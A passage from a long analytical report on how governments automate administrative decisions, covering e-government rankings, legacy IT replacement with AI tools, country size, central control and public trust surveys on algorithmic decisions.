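Rwanda and Libya have similar total scores, but Rwanda offers better online services than the average European country to a population with poor internet connections, while Libya has excellent connections and almost no online services. If one of the two begins to automate decisions, it will probably be Rwanda.

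The World Bank's index covers internal systems, such as payroll, tax and data exchange, in more detail, and averages 48 indicators in four groups. It relies much more on governments' own reports. More than 1,000 officials from 158 economies answered its survey, and the Bank's staff checked their answers, partly with AI tools. For the other 39 economies, the staff used public sources. A country that didn't take part may therefore score low because the staff couldn't find evidence of a system it has.

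The two indices overlap, because the World Bank includes all three UN scores among its indicators, but they can still give very different results. Poland has just entered the UN's top class but is in the World Bank's second group. Uganda is in the Bank's top group, alongside Germany.

### Who moved up

South Korea came first in the 2026 UN survey, followed by Denmark, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026). Estonia fell from second in 2024 to eighth. Emirates 24|7's *UAE rises to fifth globally in E-Government Development Index* (2026) reports that the UAE rose six places in two years. Saudi Arabia has risen faster, from 43rd in 2020 to fourth. Sputnik's Arabic service reports that Saudi Arabia came first in the world for digital services.

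Kazakhstan climbed from 24th to 16th in the UN E-Government Development Index and joined the top class of 21 countries for the first time, along with Ireland and Poland. According to its digital ministry, the country rose because it went from 41st to 13th for mobile connectivity and internet access, and because it linked government databases so that people no longer have to submit the same information repeatedly (Kemelova, 2026, *Kazakhstan Rises to 16th Place in UN E-Government Development Index*).

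Part of this rise may come from a change in scoring. According to EconoTimes' *South Korea Leads 2026 U.N. E-Government Survey After 12-Year Gap* (2026), the infrastructure score now also covers digital identity and data exchange. A country that had recently built both could gain places without improving its telecoms network. The change makes the survey more useful for judging readiness for AI, since agents need both, but it also makes the 2024 and 2026 ranks harder to compare.

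The index also makes catching up look easier than it is. No country can score above 1, and the leaders are already close to it, so a country that offers every feature on the list cannot move further ahead. Kazakhstan's 0.94 shows that it offers most of what the leaders offer, but not that its services work as well or that people use them as much. Kemelova provides some evidence of use, reporting 51 million services through the national portal from January to October 2026, about three for each registered user.

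The two rankings seem to contradict each other on the lowest-ranked countries. In the UN survey, the average score of the least developed countries rose 16%, compared with 4.6% for the world. They started from 0.35, so they gained about 0.06 points, roughly twice the world's gain. If both continued at this pace, the least developed countries would take nearly two decades to reach the world average.

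The World Bank found that the gap between the average scores of its top and bottom groups widened from 0.677 in 2022 to 0.722 in 2025, while the top group grew from about 35% of economies to 41%. Some of the widening may be an artefact, because when the best performer in the bottom group moves up, the average of those left behind falls even if none of them has got worse. The results by income do not have this flaw, and they also show a widening gap. Upper-middle-income economies gained 0.052 points on average, while low-income economies lost 0.026.

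Much of the contradiction could arise because the indices measure different things. The UN score rises when phones spread and a government adds services to its website. The World Bank also assesses the systems behind the website, and some poor countries have gone backwards on these. Since 2022, about 11% of economies have lost ground on payroll systems and 10% on systems for managing staff, mostly those affected by conflict or weak institutions. Comin and Mestieri found the same pattern, with technology arriving sooner but being used less intensively.

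Money is one reason. The World Bank's *Bridging the gap in GovTech* (Vasconcelos and Dener) notes that many digital reforms depend heavily on foreign grants. A donor may be willing to pay for a new portal, but somebody has to pay to maintain it five years later.

### Late but not poor

The countries that have climbed fastest started late, but they were not poor. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could buy whatever technology they lacked. Kazakhstan has less money, but it has had a national portal since 2006 and gives every citizen an identification number. South Korea industrialised late but introduced resident numbers in the 1960s, so it has long experience with administrative data. All four had, or could quickly build, the complementary capabilities that Steinmueller considers necessary.

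Poor countries with a capable government and one or two strong foundations can move quickly in a single field, as Kenya did with payments and Togo did with emergency aid. A few go further. Two of the 26 low-income economies in the World Bank's index, Rwanda and Uganda, are in the top group, though their officials' answers may have inflated their scores somewhat. About 85% of the 26 are in the bottom two groups. In most of these countries, rented AI will probably provide useful assistants and an occasional impressive pilot project long before it decides a large share of cases.

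Saudi Arabia and the UAE now rank above Estonia in the UN index, but the index doesn't measure whether people or software make the decisions. Estonia already lets software decide unemployment claims, and Norway, which is outside the top ten, does the same with tax. The UAE's new agents still seem only to assist. The late starters have caught up in online services, but to overtake the leaders in delegation they would have to let software decide, and their high rankings are only weak evidence that they will.

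## How do old systems, country size and central control affect the pace?

Estonia lets software refuse an unemployment claim, while some German offices still print out applications that people filed online. Observers usually explain such differences by the age of a country's computer systems, its size, or the power of its central government. Estonia had an advantage on all three, since it inherited few systems, has 1.4 million people and isn't a federation. Comparing it with Germany therefore can't show which of these mattered, and telling them apart requires other cases.

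### How old systems get in the way

Pension Credit is a British benefit for pensioners on low incomes. People can apply online, but caseworkers then retype the details into several separate old systems. The UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025) calls this a "digital veneer". An AI agent might assess such a claim in seconds, but it would still need access to those systems to check the facts and order the payment.

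Missing documentation is a harder problem. Suppose a pension record contains the code "7", and the programmer who introduced it in 1988 has retired. The code might mean that a widow receives part of her husband's pension, or only that somebody once queried his address. Until someone finds out what the code means, software can't safely make any decision that depends on it.

A rule that requires a signature on paper blocks automation even when the software is ready, because the procedure is incomplete until a person signs. Britain has similar rules. Deaths typically have to be registered in person, and a business that wants a vehicle operating licence has to advertise in a local newspaper. Parliament could easily remove such rules, but somebody has to find them and care enough to ask for the change.

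The British review estimated that 28% of central government systems were legacy systems in 2024, up from 26% a year earlier. The estimate is rough, since about 15% of the organisations surveyed could not estimate their own share. Maintaining old systems uses up money that could replace them. It often costs three to four times as much as maintaining modern alternatives, and bodies such as the welfare department spend 70 to 85% of their technology budgets on upkeep. Half of the respondents said that money for replacing old systems frequently goes elsewhere. The driver licensing agency, for example, had to spend it on changes in electric vehicle policy.

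The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023) counted 11 cross-government digital strategies in 25 years, all of which aimed partly to deal with legacy systems. The police were still using a criminal records database from 1974.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found much the same in *Information Technology* (2025), which identified the 11 federal systems most in need of replacement. They were between 23 and 60 years old, and seven had known security weaknesses. Only three had complete replacement plans. GAO had made a similar list of ten in 2019, and by February 2025 agencies had finished modernising three of them.

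But old systems can also be highly automated. The Dutch tax software whose rules nobody could isolate still decided about 90% of returns. Old systems therefore raise a country's current share of automated decisions but make further automation more expensive.

Old systems can also supply data to newer services. When Britain left the European Union, millions of EU citizens had to prove that they lived in Britain, and the Home Office worked with the tax and welfare departments to verify residence automatically for over six million people. The tax department still runs software in COBOL, a programming language from the late 1950s, and uses clumsy but effective extra programs to share the data in it.

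### Has AI made old code cheaper to replace?

To replace an old system, an agency has to find out what the code does, write new code that does the same, and switch over without interrupting anyone's payments. AI helps most with the first two steps.

Croatia's public IT provider used an AI tool to document programs from the early 1990s that had little or no documentation. IBM, which sells the tool, reports in *Unravelling the past, rebuilding the future, with Bob* (2026) that the work went ten times faster and that operators verified the results as fully accurate. The non-profit research organisation MITRE was more cautious in *Legacy IT Modernization with AI* (2025). Its tests on old government code showed that language models could reliably describe the programs' logic at scale, but that automatic quality measures didn't match the judgement of human experts. Experts therefore had to check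 the descriptions themselves, and people who know these systems are scarce.

Writing new code to replace old systems has become easier as AI models have improved. In *Air Force Business and Enterprise Systems Directorate Advances Code Modernization with AI*, Stanley describes a US Air Force project that used o3-mini, a much weaker model than today's, and often got incoherent code at the first attempt. Smith (2026) reports in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* that OpenAI's newest models mostly passed the company's COBOL migration tests in October 2026. Smith considers the real test to be whether the new code preserves the old system's business logic, exact arithmetic and behaviour in live use.

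Replacing an old program is partly a legal question for a benefits agency. If the agency pays ten million pensions and the new program calculates one in a thousand differently, 10,000 people get a different amount. The agency can run both programs on the same cases and compare the results, but someone then has to decide which result is right. A perfect copy would also preserve old mistakes, such as the reading of the Dutch student travel rules that a court rejected.

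The most impressive savings come from the Canadian province of Alberta. In *They Said It Would Cost $54 Million. We Said “No Thanks.”*, its technology minister, Glubish, describes two failing systems that tracked government buildings and construction projects. Three attempts to replace them had failed since 2016, and outside firms would have charged about $54 million over four years to replace just one of the systems. A small team of public servants built replacements for both. They used AI to turn more than 50 hours of screen recordings into detailed specifications within minutes, but still had to do some of the development by hand. After ten months they had spent $858,000, and 643 employees were using the new systems. Glubish expects the final cost to be about $2.64 million, which at the current rate of spending means another 15 months of work.

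Even if the project ends up costing twice as much, it will still be a bargain. But AI doesn't account for all of the savings. The province also abandoned a procurement whose vague requirements had, as Glubish says, made the bids expensive, and a small team in close contact with its users might have saved a good deal without AI. The new systems manage buildings, so if one of them records the wrong value for a school, a clerk can correct it. A similar error in a pension system could leave someone without their pension until it was fixed.

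Alberta's broader claims are harder to assess. Hemmadi (2026) reports in The Logic that the province claims AI could cut the cost of modernising its technology to 5% of the $2 billion it would otherwise take. But BetaKit's *Alberta is open-sourcing its AI playbook for government* gives $2 billion as the estimated cost of having people check 466 million lines of code for errors and vulnerabilities, which a team of AI agents did in 20 hours. Such a check is useful, but it doesn't replace the old code. According to Global News' *Alberta to update or patch software after spike in cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the province budgeted $40 million this year to update or patch 66 old applications, about $600,000 each.

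The US tax service, the IRS, tried to do this on a much larger scale. In 2025 it paused its modernisation work, decided to rely more on generative AI to convert old code, and aimed to finish most of the work within two years. Government Executive's *IRS lacks transparent plans to leverage tech* (2026) reports that more than a year later GAO still hadn't received details of the new plan. Meanwhile, the IRS had lost 31% of its IT staff. It did start using a new processing engine for its main file of individual taxpayers, but that file is connected to hundreds of other applications. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled people to develop or support AI tools.

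The two cases differ in staffing as well as system size. Alberta gave AI tools to experienced developers who worked closely with the old software's users, while the IRS lost nearly a third of its technical staff and hoped AI would make up for the loss.

Other governments still treat old systems as a serious obstacle. The British technology department closed some of its AI pilots this spring to replace outdated systems faster, which it called "our most urgent task", according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). Wilkinson (2026) reports in *DOJ’s top IT official wants to ‘tear down’ legacy systems* that the US Justice Department's head of IT said in November that she wanted to tear old systems down but had no new money. Even Anthropic, which has every reason to emphasise speed, acknowledges in *How to prepare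 for AI-driven code modernization projects* that agents can finish the code in months but managing the change sets the pace.

AI has probably made small and medium-sized internal systems much cheaper to replace. No government appears to have reported completing an AI-led replacement of a national tax or benefits system, so the savings on those systems are still a forecast.

An agency may also use AI to work with its old software instead of replacing it. Before Alberta rebuilt its systems, some employees spent all day copying information from one part of the old software to another. An AI agent could do that, much as Trelleborg's scripts operate existing programs. This would let countries with old systems delegate work sooner than if they rewrote the software first. But it would also give the agency a reason to keep the old software for another decade, and add another layer that somebody has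 to understand.

### Estonia's fresh start and Germany's online access law

When Estonia regained its independence from the Soviet Union in 1991, it had few computer systems worth keeping. It made its most important choices about ten years later. A law passed in 2000 gave digital signatures the same force as handwritten ones. In 2001 the government launched X-Road, a common system for exchanging data. Each agency keeps its own register and answers requests from others through secure servers that sign and log every exchange. From 2002 the state issued compulsory identity cards with a chip that let people identify themselves and sign online.

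Together these replaced the paper signature, connected the registers and made it possible to verify identity online. X-Road works with old registers as long as they can answer requests in a standard form. The unemployment fund's software can therefore check a claimant's record without anyone retyping it.

Germany's online access law of 2017 required the federal government, the 16 states and the municipalities to offer their services online by the end of 2022. Officials grouped the services into 575 bundles, of which only about a hundred were available nationwide at the deadline. In 2022 the federal and state governments had agreed to concentrate on 35 priority services, but they didn't finish those on time either. The amended law of 2024 set no new general deadline. It gives people an enforceable right to online access starting later in the decade, but only for federal services.

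The German law also aimed at the wrong part of the process. An authority could comply by putting a form online, even if an official then printed it out. Estonia started with identity and data exchange, which the public doesn't see but which software needs to decide a case.

Datsiv (2025), in *The Role of Government Support and Legacy Barriers in Digital Transformation*, cites research attributing Germany's delays to old software, isolated databases and the lack of a standard platform across the states. The old software is a legacy problem and the missing platform is a federal one, and they reinforce each other because 16 states and about 11,000 municipalities have had decades to buy systems that don't work together.

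Latvia and Lithuania are a better test of how much Estonia's fresh start mattered. They became independent in the same year, are also small and unitary, and inherited equally little, but they moved more slowly. Latvia introduced electronic identity cards in 2012, ten years after Estonia. Eastern Germany also rebuilt its administration after 1990, on the West German model, but its digital government did not come to match Estonia's. A fresh start seems to have made good choices easier but not necessarily likely.

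Estonia's advantage did not last. By the 2010s it had old systems of its own, and its chief information officer was promoting a rule that no important public system should be more than 13 years old.

Datsiv's undergraduate thesis also tries to measure the effect of old systems across the world. It compares countries' scores in the UN's 2024 index with indicators such as whether payroll systems exchange data and whether social insurance records are digital. None of the indicators of old or unconnected systems had a statistically significant negative effect. This is only weak evidence that old systems don't matter, because the indicators are a poor measure of a system's age, the model doesn't control for income, and the countries that computerised first tend to be rich and to have both old systems and good websites.

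### Does it help to be small?

A small country has fewer agencies to connect and fewer people who can object. In Estonia, the officials responsible for the main registers could meet in one room. But software costs about the same to write for a small population as for a large one. A €50 million system costs about €36 per Estonian and 60 cents per German. *Openness, country size and government* (Alesina and Wacziarg, 1998) found that smaller countries generally spend a larger share of their income on government consumption, as one would expect if part of the cost of a state is fixed.

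Small states also depend more on foreign suppliers. Estonia's identity cards used a chip made by a German company, and in 2017 researchers found a flaw in it. Estonia had to suspend the certificates of about 760,000 cards, a number equal to more than half its population, until the holders updated them. A large country could have the same problem, but would find it easier to maintain a second supplier. Small states can share some of these costs. Estonia and Finland now develop X-Road together, and Iceland has joined them.

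Data on digital identity allow a rough test of whether small states move faster. Global Government Forum's *OECD warns ‘institutional incoherence’ is undermining members’ digital ambitions* (2026) lists nine countries in which more than 90% of citizens use digital identity: Belgium, Chile, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, South Korea, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. Eight of the nine have 20 million people or fewer, but so do 24 of the 36 OECD members in the survey, so a random group of nine would include about six. The difference could easily be chance. Estonia isn't on the list, although everyone there must have an identity card.

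Federations also do about as well as chance would predict. Six of the 36 are federations, so one or two should appear among the nine, and one, Belgium, does. Australia, a federation of 27 million people, ranked in the top three of the OECD's latest digital government index, with South Korea and Portugal. However, the OECD has no 2025 data for Germany or the United States, the two federations that people most often cite as slow.

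India built its identity system quickly despite being a federation and the most populous country in the world. The central government built the identity and payment systems, but the states ran many of the benefits, so Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand could treat people without a working card very differently. Brazil, another large federation, lets software decide pension claims because a single federal institute handles them.

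The number of separate bodies that do the same job may therefore be what slows automation. The United States has a single national system for travel authorisations, and software grants most of them. It leaves unemployment insurance largely to the states. Many states still ran it on COBOL when claims surged in the pandemic, and they suffered severe delays. Income and national culture can't explain a difference within one country, although the two tasks also differ in difficulty. Sweden is a small unitary state, but its 290 municipalities each administer social assistance, and only about a tenth of them have automated any of it. Estonia, by contrast, has a single unemployment fund.

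Merging local governments reduces the number of organisations a country has to persuade, connect and train, even though its population stays the same. Denmark merged 271 municipalities into 98 in 2007.

### Orders from the centre

A strong central government can tell every ministry to use the same identity system and remove ministers who don't comply. Where nobody has this power, agencies tend to build their own systems. Political control evidently doesn't guarantee control over computer systems. Britain is a unitary state whose prime minister normally controls parliament, yet the British review found 44 different accounts for using government services in 2021.

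South Korea's interior ministry has binding legal authority to choose, rank and manage e-government projects, according to Global Government Forum. Alberta, a province in Canada's federal system, has put one ministry in charge of technology for all its departments. Both are democracies, so a government can centralise control of its technology without concentrating political power.

Leaders also need staff who can carry out their orders. The leaders of the IRS could stop a project on which it had spent $61 million, but they could not replace 2,600 technicians by ordering it. Even well-run administrations find strategy easier than implementation. In the latest OECD index, member governments average 0.87 out of 1 for strategy, 0.78 for implementation and 0.65 for monitoring.

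An authoritarian government's power is most likely to work against it when it monitors AI. If a minister's career depends on reporting success, and no court, newspaper or auditor can contradict him, the ruler may not find out that the software is refusing the wrong people. Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, measured a similar effect in economic statistics. He compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of countries' lights at night and estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%. They are unlikely to report more honestly on their AI agents.

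Differences in auditing also distort the comparison between countries. Brazil's error rates are public because an independent audit court examined the refusals, and the IRS looks bad partly because GAO has repeatedly asked it for a plan. The UAE publishes nothing comparable, so counting known failures would make it look better than countries with stronger auditors.

Cross-country studies don't show a clear advantage for autocracies. Milner (2006), in *The Digital Divide*, found that the internet spread faster in democracies during the 1990s, even after controlling for income. *Understanding the rise of e-participation in non-democracies* (Åström, Karlsson and colleagues, 2012) found that the early link between democracy and online public participation, such as consultations on government websites, had more or less vanished by about 2010. In non-democratic countries, integration into the world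 economy predicted online participation well, which suggests that some governments built these sites partly to impress foreigners.

The first study found that democracies still had an advantage in internet access after controlling for income, but the second suggests that such advantages can disappear. Neither study measured whether officials or machines decide on permits and pensions. No international dataset appears to count automated decisions, so nobody can yet estimate how regime type affects delegation.

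Income and regime type vary less among the Gulf states, which allows a small comparison. Saudi Arabia came sixth in the UN index in 2024 and the UAE 11th. Qatar, which is richer per head than Saudi Arabia, much smaller and just as centralised, came 53rd. Eritrea also has an all-powerful president, but it ranks near the bottom. Central control lets a ruler who cares about digital government move quickly, but it doesn't guarantee that he cares or has a competent civil service.

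### Which explanation holds up best?

The evidence that old systems slow delegation is stronger than the evidence for size or central control. The British government's review and GAO's audit both document the problem, and the review describes how it happens, including caseworkers retyping applications. How much old systems slow a whole country is unknown, and the effect will probably weaken as AI gets better at reading, operating and rewriting old code. The evidence for size is the weakest, because the disadvantages of being small roughly offset the advantages, and some of the most important cases are exceptions.

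Central control lies in between, if it means one body with authority over identity, data exchange and technology budgets. Authoritarian rule may well speed up announcements, and perhaps deployment in rich and capable states, but the evidence that it speeds up digital government by itself is weak.

In several leading countries, the effects of old systems, country size and central control can't be separated. Singapore and the UAE are small, have strong executives and built much of their digital administration recently and with plenty of money. Germany is large, federal and full of old software, and each of these makes the others harder to fix. South Korea is more informative because it is fairly large and computerised early but still leads the rankings, and it has a ministry that can overrule the others. Britain has a powerful government and no federal structure, but no single body is in charge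 of its old systems, and caseworkers still retype applications.

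## Does public trust speed up delegation?

Even a government with modern systems and a strong central ministry may hesitate to automate decisions if the public objects. There are two opposing accounts of how public trust affects this hesitation.

Public trust may speed up delegation, as in the Nordic countries, where people expect the state to treat them decently and so let it link their tax, income and family records. Software can then decide cases from the linked data. Distrust of officials may also speed up delegation, because people who think officials take bribes or favour their relatives may prefer a program that does neither. Albania's government made this argument for Diella, and Kazakhstan's labour minister made a milder version of it, saying that AI makes social aid less subjective.

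If public trust matters most, Finland, Norway and Denmark are likely to delegate first, starting with tasks that need a lot of personal data, such as tax and benefits. If distrust of officials matters most, the first are likely to be more corrupt countries, starting with tasks in which officials can sell favours, such as procurement and building permits. Both explanations could be partly right, because people can trust the tax office and distrust their local police.

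### Trust in the state and confidence in its AI

The best cross-national evidence comes from the OECD's trust survey, which covered 33 member countries and five candidates for membership in 2025. Its New Zealand sample had 2,004 respondents, according to Transparency International New Zealand's *Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions*. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that, on average across the member countries, 40% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43% had low or no trust.

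The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that 52% of the survey's respondents thought a public agency would be likely to use their personal data only for legitimate purposes, ranging from 79% in Finland to 34% in Colombia. Finland's lead is consistent with the idea that public trust speeds up delegation. But only 32% of all respondents were confident that government agencies using AI would protect personal information from unauthorised access or misuse. AI may not explain the whole 20-point gap, since the second question also covers hacking.

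The survey asked about six outcomes: data protection, better tailored services, lower costs, human oversight, transparency and fairness. About 35% of people were confident of none of them, and 22% were confident of five or six. More than 40% of people in Norway, Iceland and Estonia had low confidence in their government's use of AI, while South Koreans and the Swiss were much more positive. Norway and Estonia already let software decide tax and unemployment claims, so public scepticism has not prevented automation there.

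Within a country, people who trust the government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with more trusting populations are not necessarily more optimistic. This is a problem for the idea that trust helps explain which states delegate first, because that idea depends on differences between countries.

The 52% figure is also a weak guide to opinions about AI. On average, people who expected legitimate use of their data were confident of only 0.25 more of the six outcomes than people who did not. The difference was 0.75 between people who expected the government to regulate new technology well and those who did not. Neither difference is proof of a cause, since people who think well of the government may answer every question favourably. About a quarter of people gave neutral answers or said they did not know, so many opinions are probably unsettled.

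People express much more trust in AI when pollsters compare it with politicians. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, surveys people around the world about AI. Its *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% of respondents trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives, and that chatbots also rank above civil servants. Almost half would like an AI model to help with decisions about local services such as taxes and permits, according to CleanTechnica's *Study suggests people trust AI more that government and social media* (2026). But one round of the survey had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, the organisation notes. That is about 16 people per country, far too few to show whether people in corrupt countries are keener on AI. Trusting a chatbot one has chosen is also different from trusting software a ministry has bought.

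*Why do citizens support algorithmic government?* (Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues, 2024) has a better sample for comparing countries, with 17,000 people in 16 OECD members. The survey listed eight reasons for governments to use algorithms, such as spending money better or avoiding officials' biases. Overall, 55.6% of respondents supported most of the reasons, ranging from 44.3% in France to 67.2% in Italy. Personal characteristics such as age, education, gender and income explained most of the variation between countries, so a national culture of trust can explain little of it.

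The most relevant poll question, from a 2024 OECD survey, was about AI that helps process and approve applications for social programmes. Of the respondents, 40% thought this was good for users, 25% thought it was not, and 30% were unsure. A government could take these figures as support for delegation or as a reason for caution.

### What makes people accept automated decisions?

Survey experiments show what changes people's opinions because researchers randomly vary what each respondent sees. *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. Respondents repeatedly chose between two systems for issuing work visas or parking permits, and the features of each system varied at random. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each feature changed the chance that a respondent would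 choose a system.

| Feature | Work visa | Parking permit, little discretion | Parking permit, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the algorithm's decisions are correct, not 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| An application costs £100, not £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| An official makes 75% of the decision, not none of it | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
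| A private company, not the government, developed it | −5 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Other departments do not receive the data | Not tested | +7 | +8 |

Accuracy, cost and the right of appeal mattered much more to respondents than having an official involved. For parking permits, the effects of involving an official were small enough that they could be due to chance. Involving an official also did not reliably make people more tolerant of a system's other faults. A government that involves an official but offers no appeal would therefore give these respondents the protection they value less.

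However, every system in the experiment used AI, so respondents could not choose a purely human process. When researchers asked British participants about using AI to allocate Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, many preferred human caseworkers even if the AI was just as fast and accurate. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* adds that mentioning an appeal to a human official increased trust slightly but barely changed people's overall view. The stakes may explain part of the difference, since claimants rely on Universal Credit for income. People may also judge an appeal differently when they compare AI with a caseworker instead of with another AI system.

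Other experiments suggest that people prefer officials and machines to work together. *Fair governance with humans and machines* found that participants thought decisions were fairest when a machine made a prediction and a human remained closely involved, and least fair when the machine decided alone. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a German experiment by Starke and Lünich with a similar result. On the five-level scale, this is support for level 2, and perhaps level 3, over level 4. Most new government AI systems are already at these lower levels, so public support for them does not show that people would accept a higher level.

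Support can also disappear quickly. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed 1,198 people in the UK short descriptions of tax administration, welfare and bail decisions. Some read about officials doing the work, and others read about AI doing it with various benefits. Trust in government was 3.71 among those who read about AI, compared with 3.21 among those who read about officials. Some of the gain may be a reaction to the promise of better service. Even this favourable description strengthened the feeling that citizens were losing control, by 0.36 points.

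A third set of descriptions kept the benefits but added one of three risks: the government would come to depend on AI, its decisions would be hard to challenge, or nobody could see how it worked. Trust fell below the level for human officials. The sense of losing control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4 on a seven-point scale, and 66 to 71% of people wanted the state to use less AI. A government that introduces AI with broad public support could therefore lose that support once people hear more about the risks, even if the system hasn't changed.

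### Do people prefer a machine to an official they distrust?

The most direct test of the distrust account concerns race and policing rather than bribery. In *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, Miller and Keiser (2021) gave 394 Americans an invented news story about a dangerous junction where the local government could either post police officers or install a red-light camera. Some saw a photograph of two Black officers, and others saw a photograph of two white officers.

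Among Black respondents, 43% preferred the camera when the officers were Black and 59% when they were white, according to Université Laval's summary of the study, *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*. Those who saw white officers were also more likely to worry about being searched (36% compared with 16%). The photograph made no significant difference to white respondents. Only 116 participants were Black, about 58 for each photograph, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the photographs were assigned at random, so the experiment is good evidence that distrust of particular officials can make people favour a machine.

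This is harder to show for corruption. In the OECD's trust survey, only 37% of people thought a government employee would be likely to refuse a bribe to speed up a service, and 43% thought it unlikely (OECD, *Day-to-day interactions with public institutions and their implications for trust*, 2026). But just 1.6% said that someone in their household had been asked for a bribe or felt compelled to pay one in the past year, although people may under-report this.

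In the OECD figures, people who expect the worst from officials are mostly less hopeful about AI, which is evidence against the idea that distrust creates demand for it. Among people who feel they may face discrimination, 40% were confident of none of the six outcomes, compared with 35% of everyone. Sidhu and colleagues found that people with populist attitudes, who tend to distrust elites, were less supportive of using algorithms for the sake of fairness. The pattern across countries is mixed. Norwegians and Icelanders, who have fairly honest officials, are sceptical about AI, which fits the idea. But Latvians, Slovaks and Bulgarians are also sceptical, though their officials are not known for honesty, and the Swiss trust their officials and are optimistic about AI.

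These results can be reconciled with Miller and Keiser's. A red-light camera applies one simple rule, so a driver can see how it might treat her more fairly than an officer would. But a question about "government agencies" using AI makes people think of a system that the same distrusted government chooses and controls. This distinction also matters for corruption, because software can stop a clerk from asking for money but can't stop corruption among the people who buy and configure it. Prosecutors accuse the heads of the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders.

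People may also like algorithms for reasons other than impartiality. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) found that most participants in an online experiment preferred an algorithm to a human for deciding how to redistribute money, but worry about human bias did not explain their choice. None of these experiments varied whether an official was corrupt, so it is plausible but untested that corruption creates public demand for AI. Politicians in countries with corrupt administrations find it useful to promise incorruptible software, which could speed up announcements even if few voters asked for it.

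### What people say and what they use

People often use systems they say they distrust. More than 90% of Chileans use digital identity, but only 37% expect public agencies to use their data legitimately. Chile is also the only OECD member in the trust survey where half or fewer of recent users are satisfied with administrative services. In Finland, use is equally high, but trust is more than twice Chile's level. In 12 other OECD countries, fewer than half of people use digital identity, according to the OECD's *Digital governments at a turning point* (2026).

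People's use of public services is a poor measure of their approval because these services have few competitors. Someone who needs a pension will fill in whatever form the state provides. The consultancy BCG's *2026 Digital Government Citizen Survey Report* (2026) found that people have used government e-services more over the past decade, but their satisfaction has not risen as much. In Estonia and Finland, the law also requires public bodies to use the national data exchange, so individual officials could not keep their registers separate even if users preferred it.

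Trust probably matters more when a country decides whether to create such systems. In 2021 about 64% of Swiss voters rejected a digital identity law under which private companies would have issued the identities. In September 2025 voters approved a state-run version, but with only 50.4% in favour. So even in one of the OECD's most trusting countries, doubts about a particular design delayed a basic part of digital government by more than four years. The objection to private companies matches what Horvath and colleagues found in Britain.

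If Norway's tax administration published how many people demand manual processing, and whether that number rises after a mistake becomes public, the figures would be a better measure of public acceptance of automation itself than another opinion poll.

### Do good services create trust?

Automation could also affect trust, if good digital services make people trust the state more. In the OECD survey, people who had used an administrative service in the past year were 3 percentage points more likely to trust the national government than those who had not, and 4 points more likely to trust the civil service. People who distrust the state may avoid its services, which would produce the same pattern. The OECD cautiously favours the view that contact raises trust, since many people have no choice about applying for a passport or a benefit.

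The differences exceeded ten points in Japan and South Korea, but were small or absent in Denmark, Finland and Norway. Perhaps the Nordic countries have already earned this trust, while Japanese and Korean services are better than people expect. If so, a late starter with a poor reputation could gain more from good services than a Nordic country would. But Estonia is a reason for caution. More than 80% of recent users there are satisfied with administrative services, yet confidence in the state's use of personal data has fallen by at least five points, and Estonians remain among the most sceptical about government AI.

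Comparing users with non-users at one point in time cannot separate cause from effect. The experiments can, but only for reactions over a few minutes. Wuttke and colleagues showed that reading about AI can change trust in government, and Miller and Keiser showed that distrust of officials can change opinions about machines, but neither study followed people through a real decision.

When Estonia switched to automatic refusals of unemployment benefit, researchers could have compared trust in the state among people refused by an official just before the change and people refused by software just after it. An agency could run a better test by randomly assigning simple claims to software or officials and asking both groups of claimants a year later how much they trust the state.

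### Does low trust slow a state without free courts or a free press?

Distrust slows a government only if people can act on it, for example by voting, suing, talking to a journalist or refusing to use a service. Residents of the UAE cannot vote out the federal government, and a foreign worker who needs a new residence permit will apply through Mira whether or not she trusts it. Their distrust would probably not delay the 50% target.

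Distrust may matter more to governments when it comes from people who can easily leave. The UAE competes for investors and skilled staff, so wrongly refusing permits to a few of them could worry ministers more than making the same mistakes with construction workers.

Opinion polls are also harder to interpret in authoritarian states. Sidhu and colleagues cite research by Kostka that found high support among affluent, urban and older people for China's social credit system, a collection of schemes for recording and punishing misconduct. Some respondents may sincerely like a system that punishes fraudsters, while others may not want to criticise the state to a stranger.

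Public anger can still have limited effects. During the pandemic, Chinese residents needed a green health code on their phones to travel or enter many buildings. In June 2022, officials in the city of Zhengzhou turned the codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red to stop them from protesting about frozen savings. After an outcry online, the authorities punished five officials, but residents gained no right to challenge a red code in an independent court and had to keep using the codes for another six months.

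Low trust is most likely to slow delegation in democracies, where a minister may lose a vote, a court case or an election over it. An authoritarian government can delegate without public trust, so rapid automation there is not evidence of public trust.

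## What does the law of each country allow?

In a democracy, people can challenge an automated decision in court, and the judge may first have to decide whether the law allowed the agency to leave the decision to software. Sweden permits automated decisions in general. Germany usually requires a specific law for them, and Finland permits them only if people have written the rules in advance.

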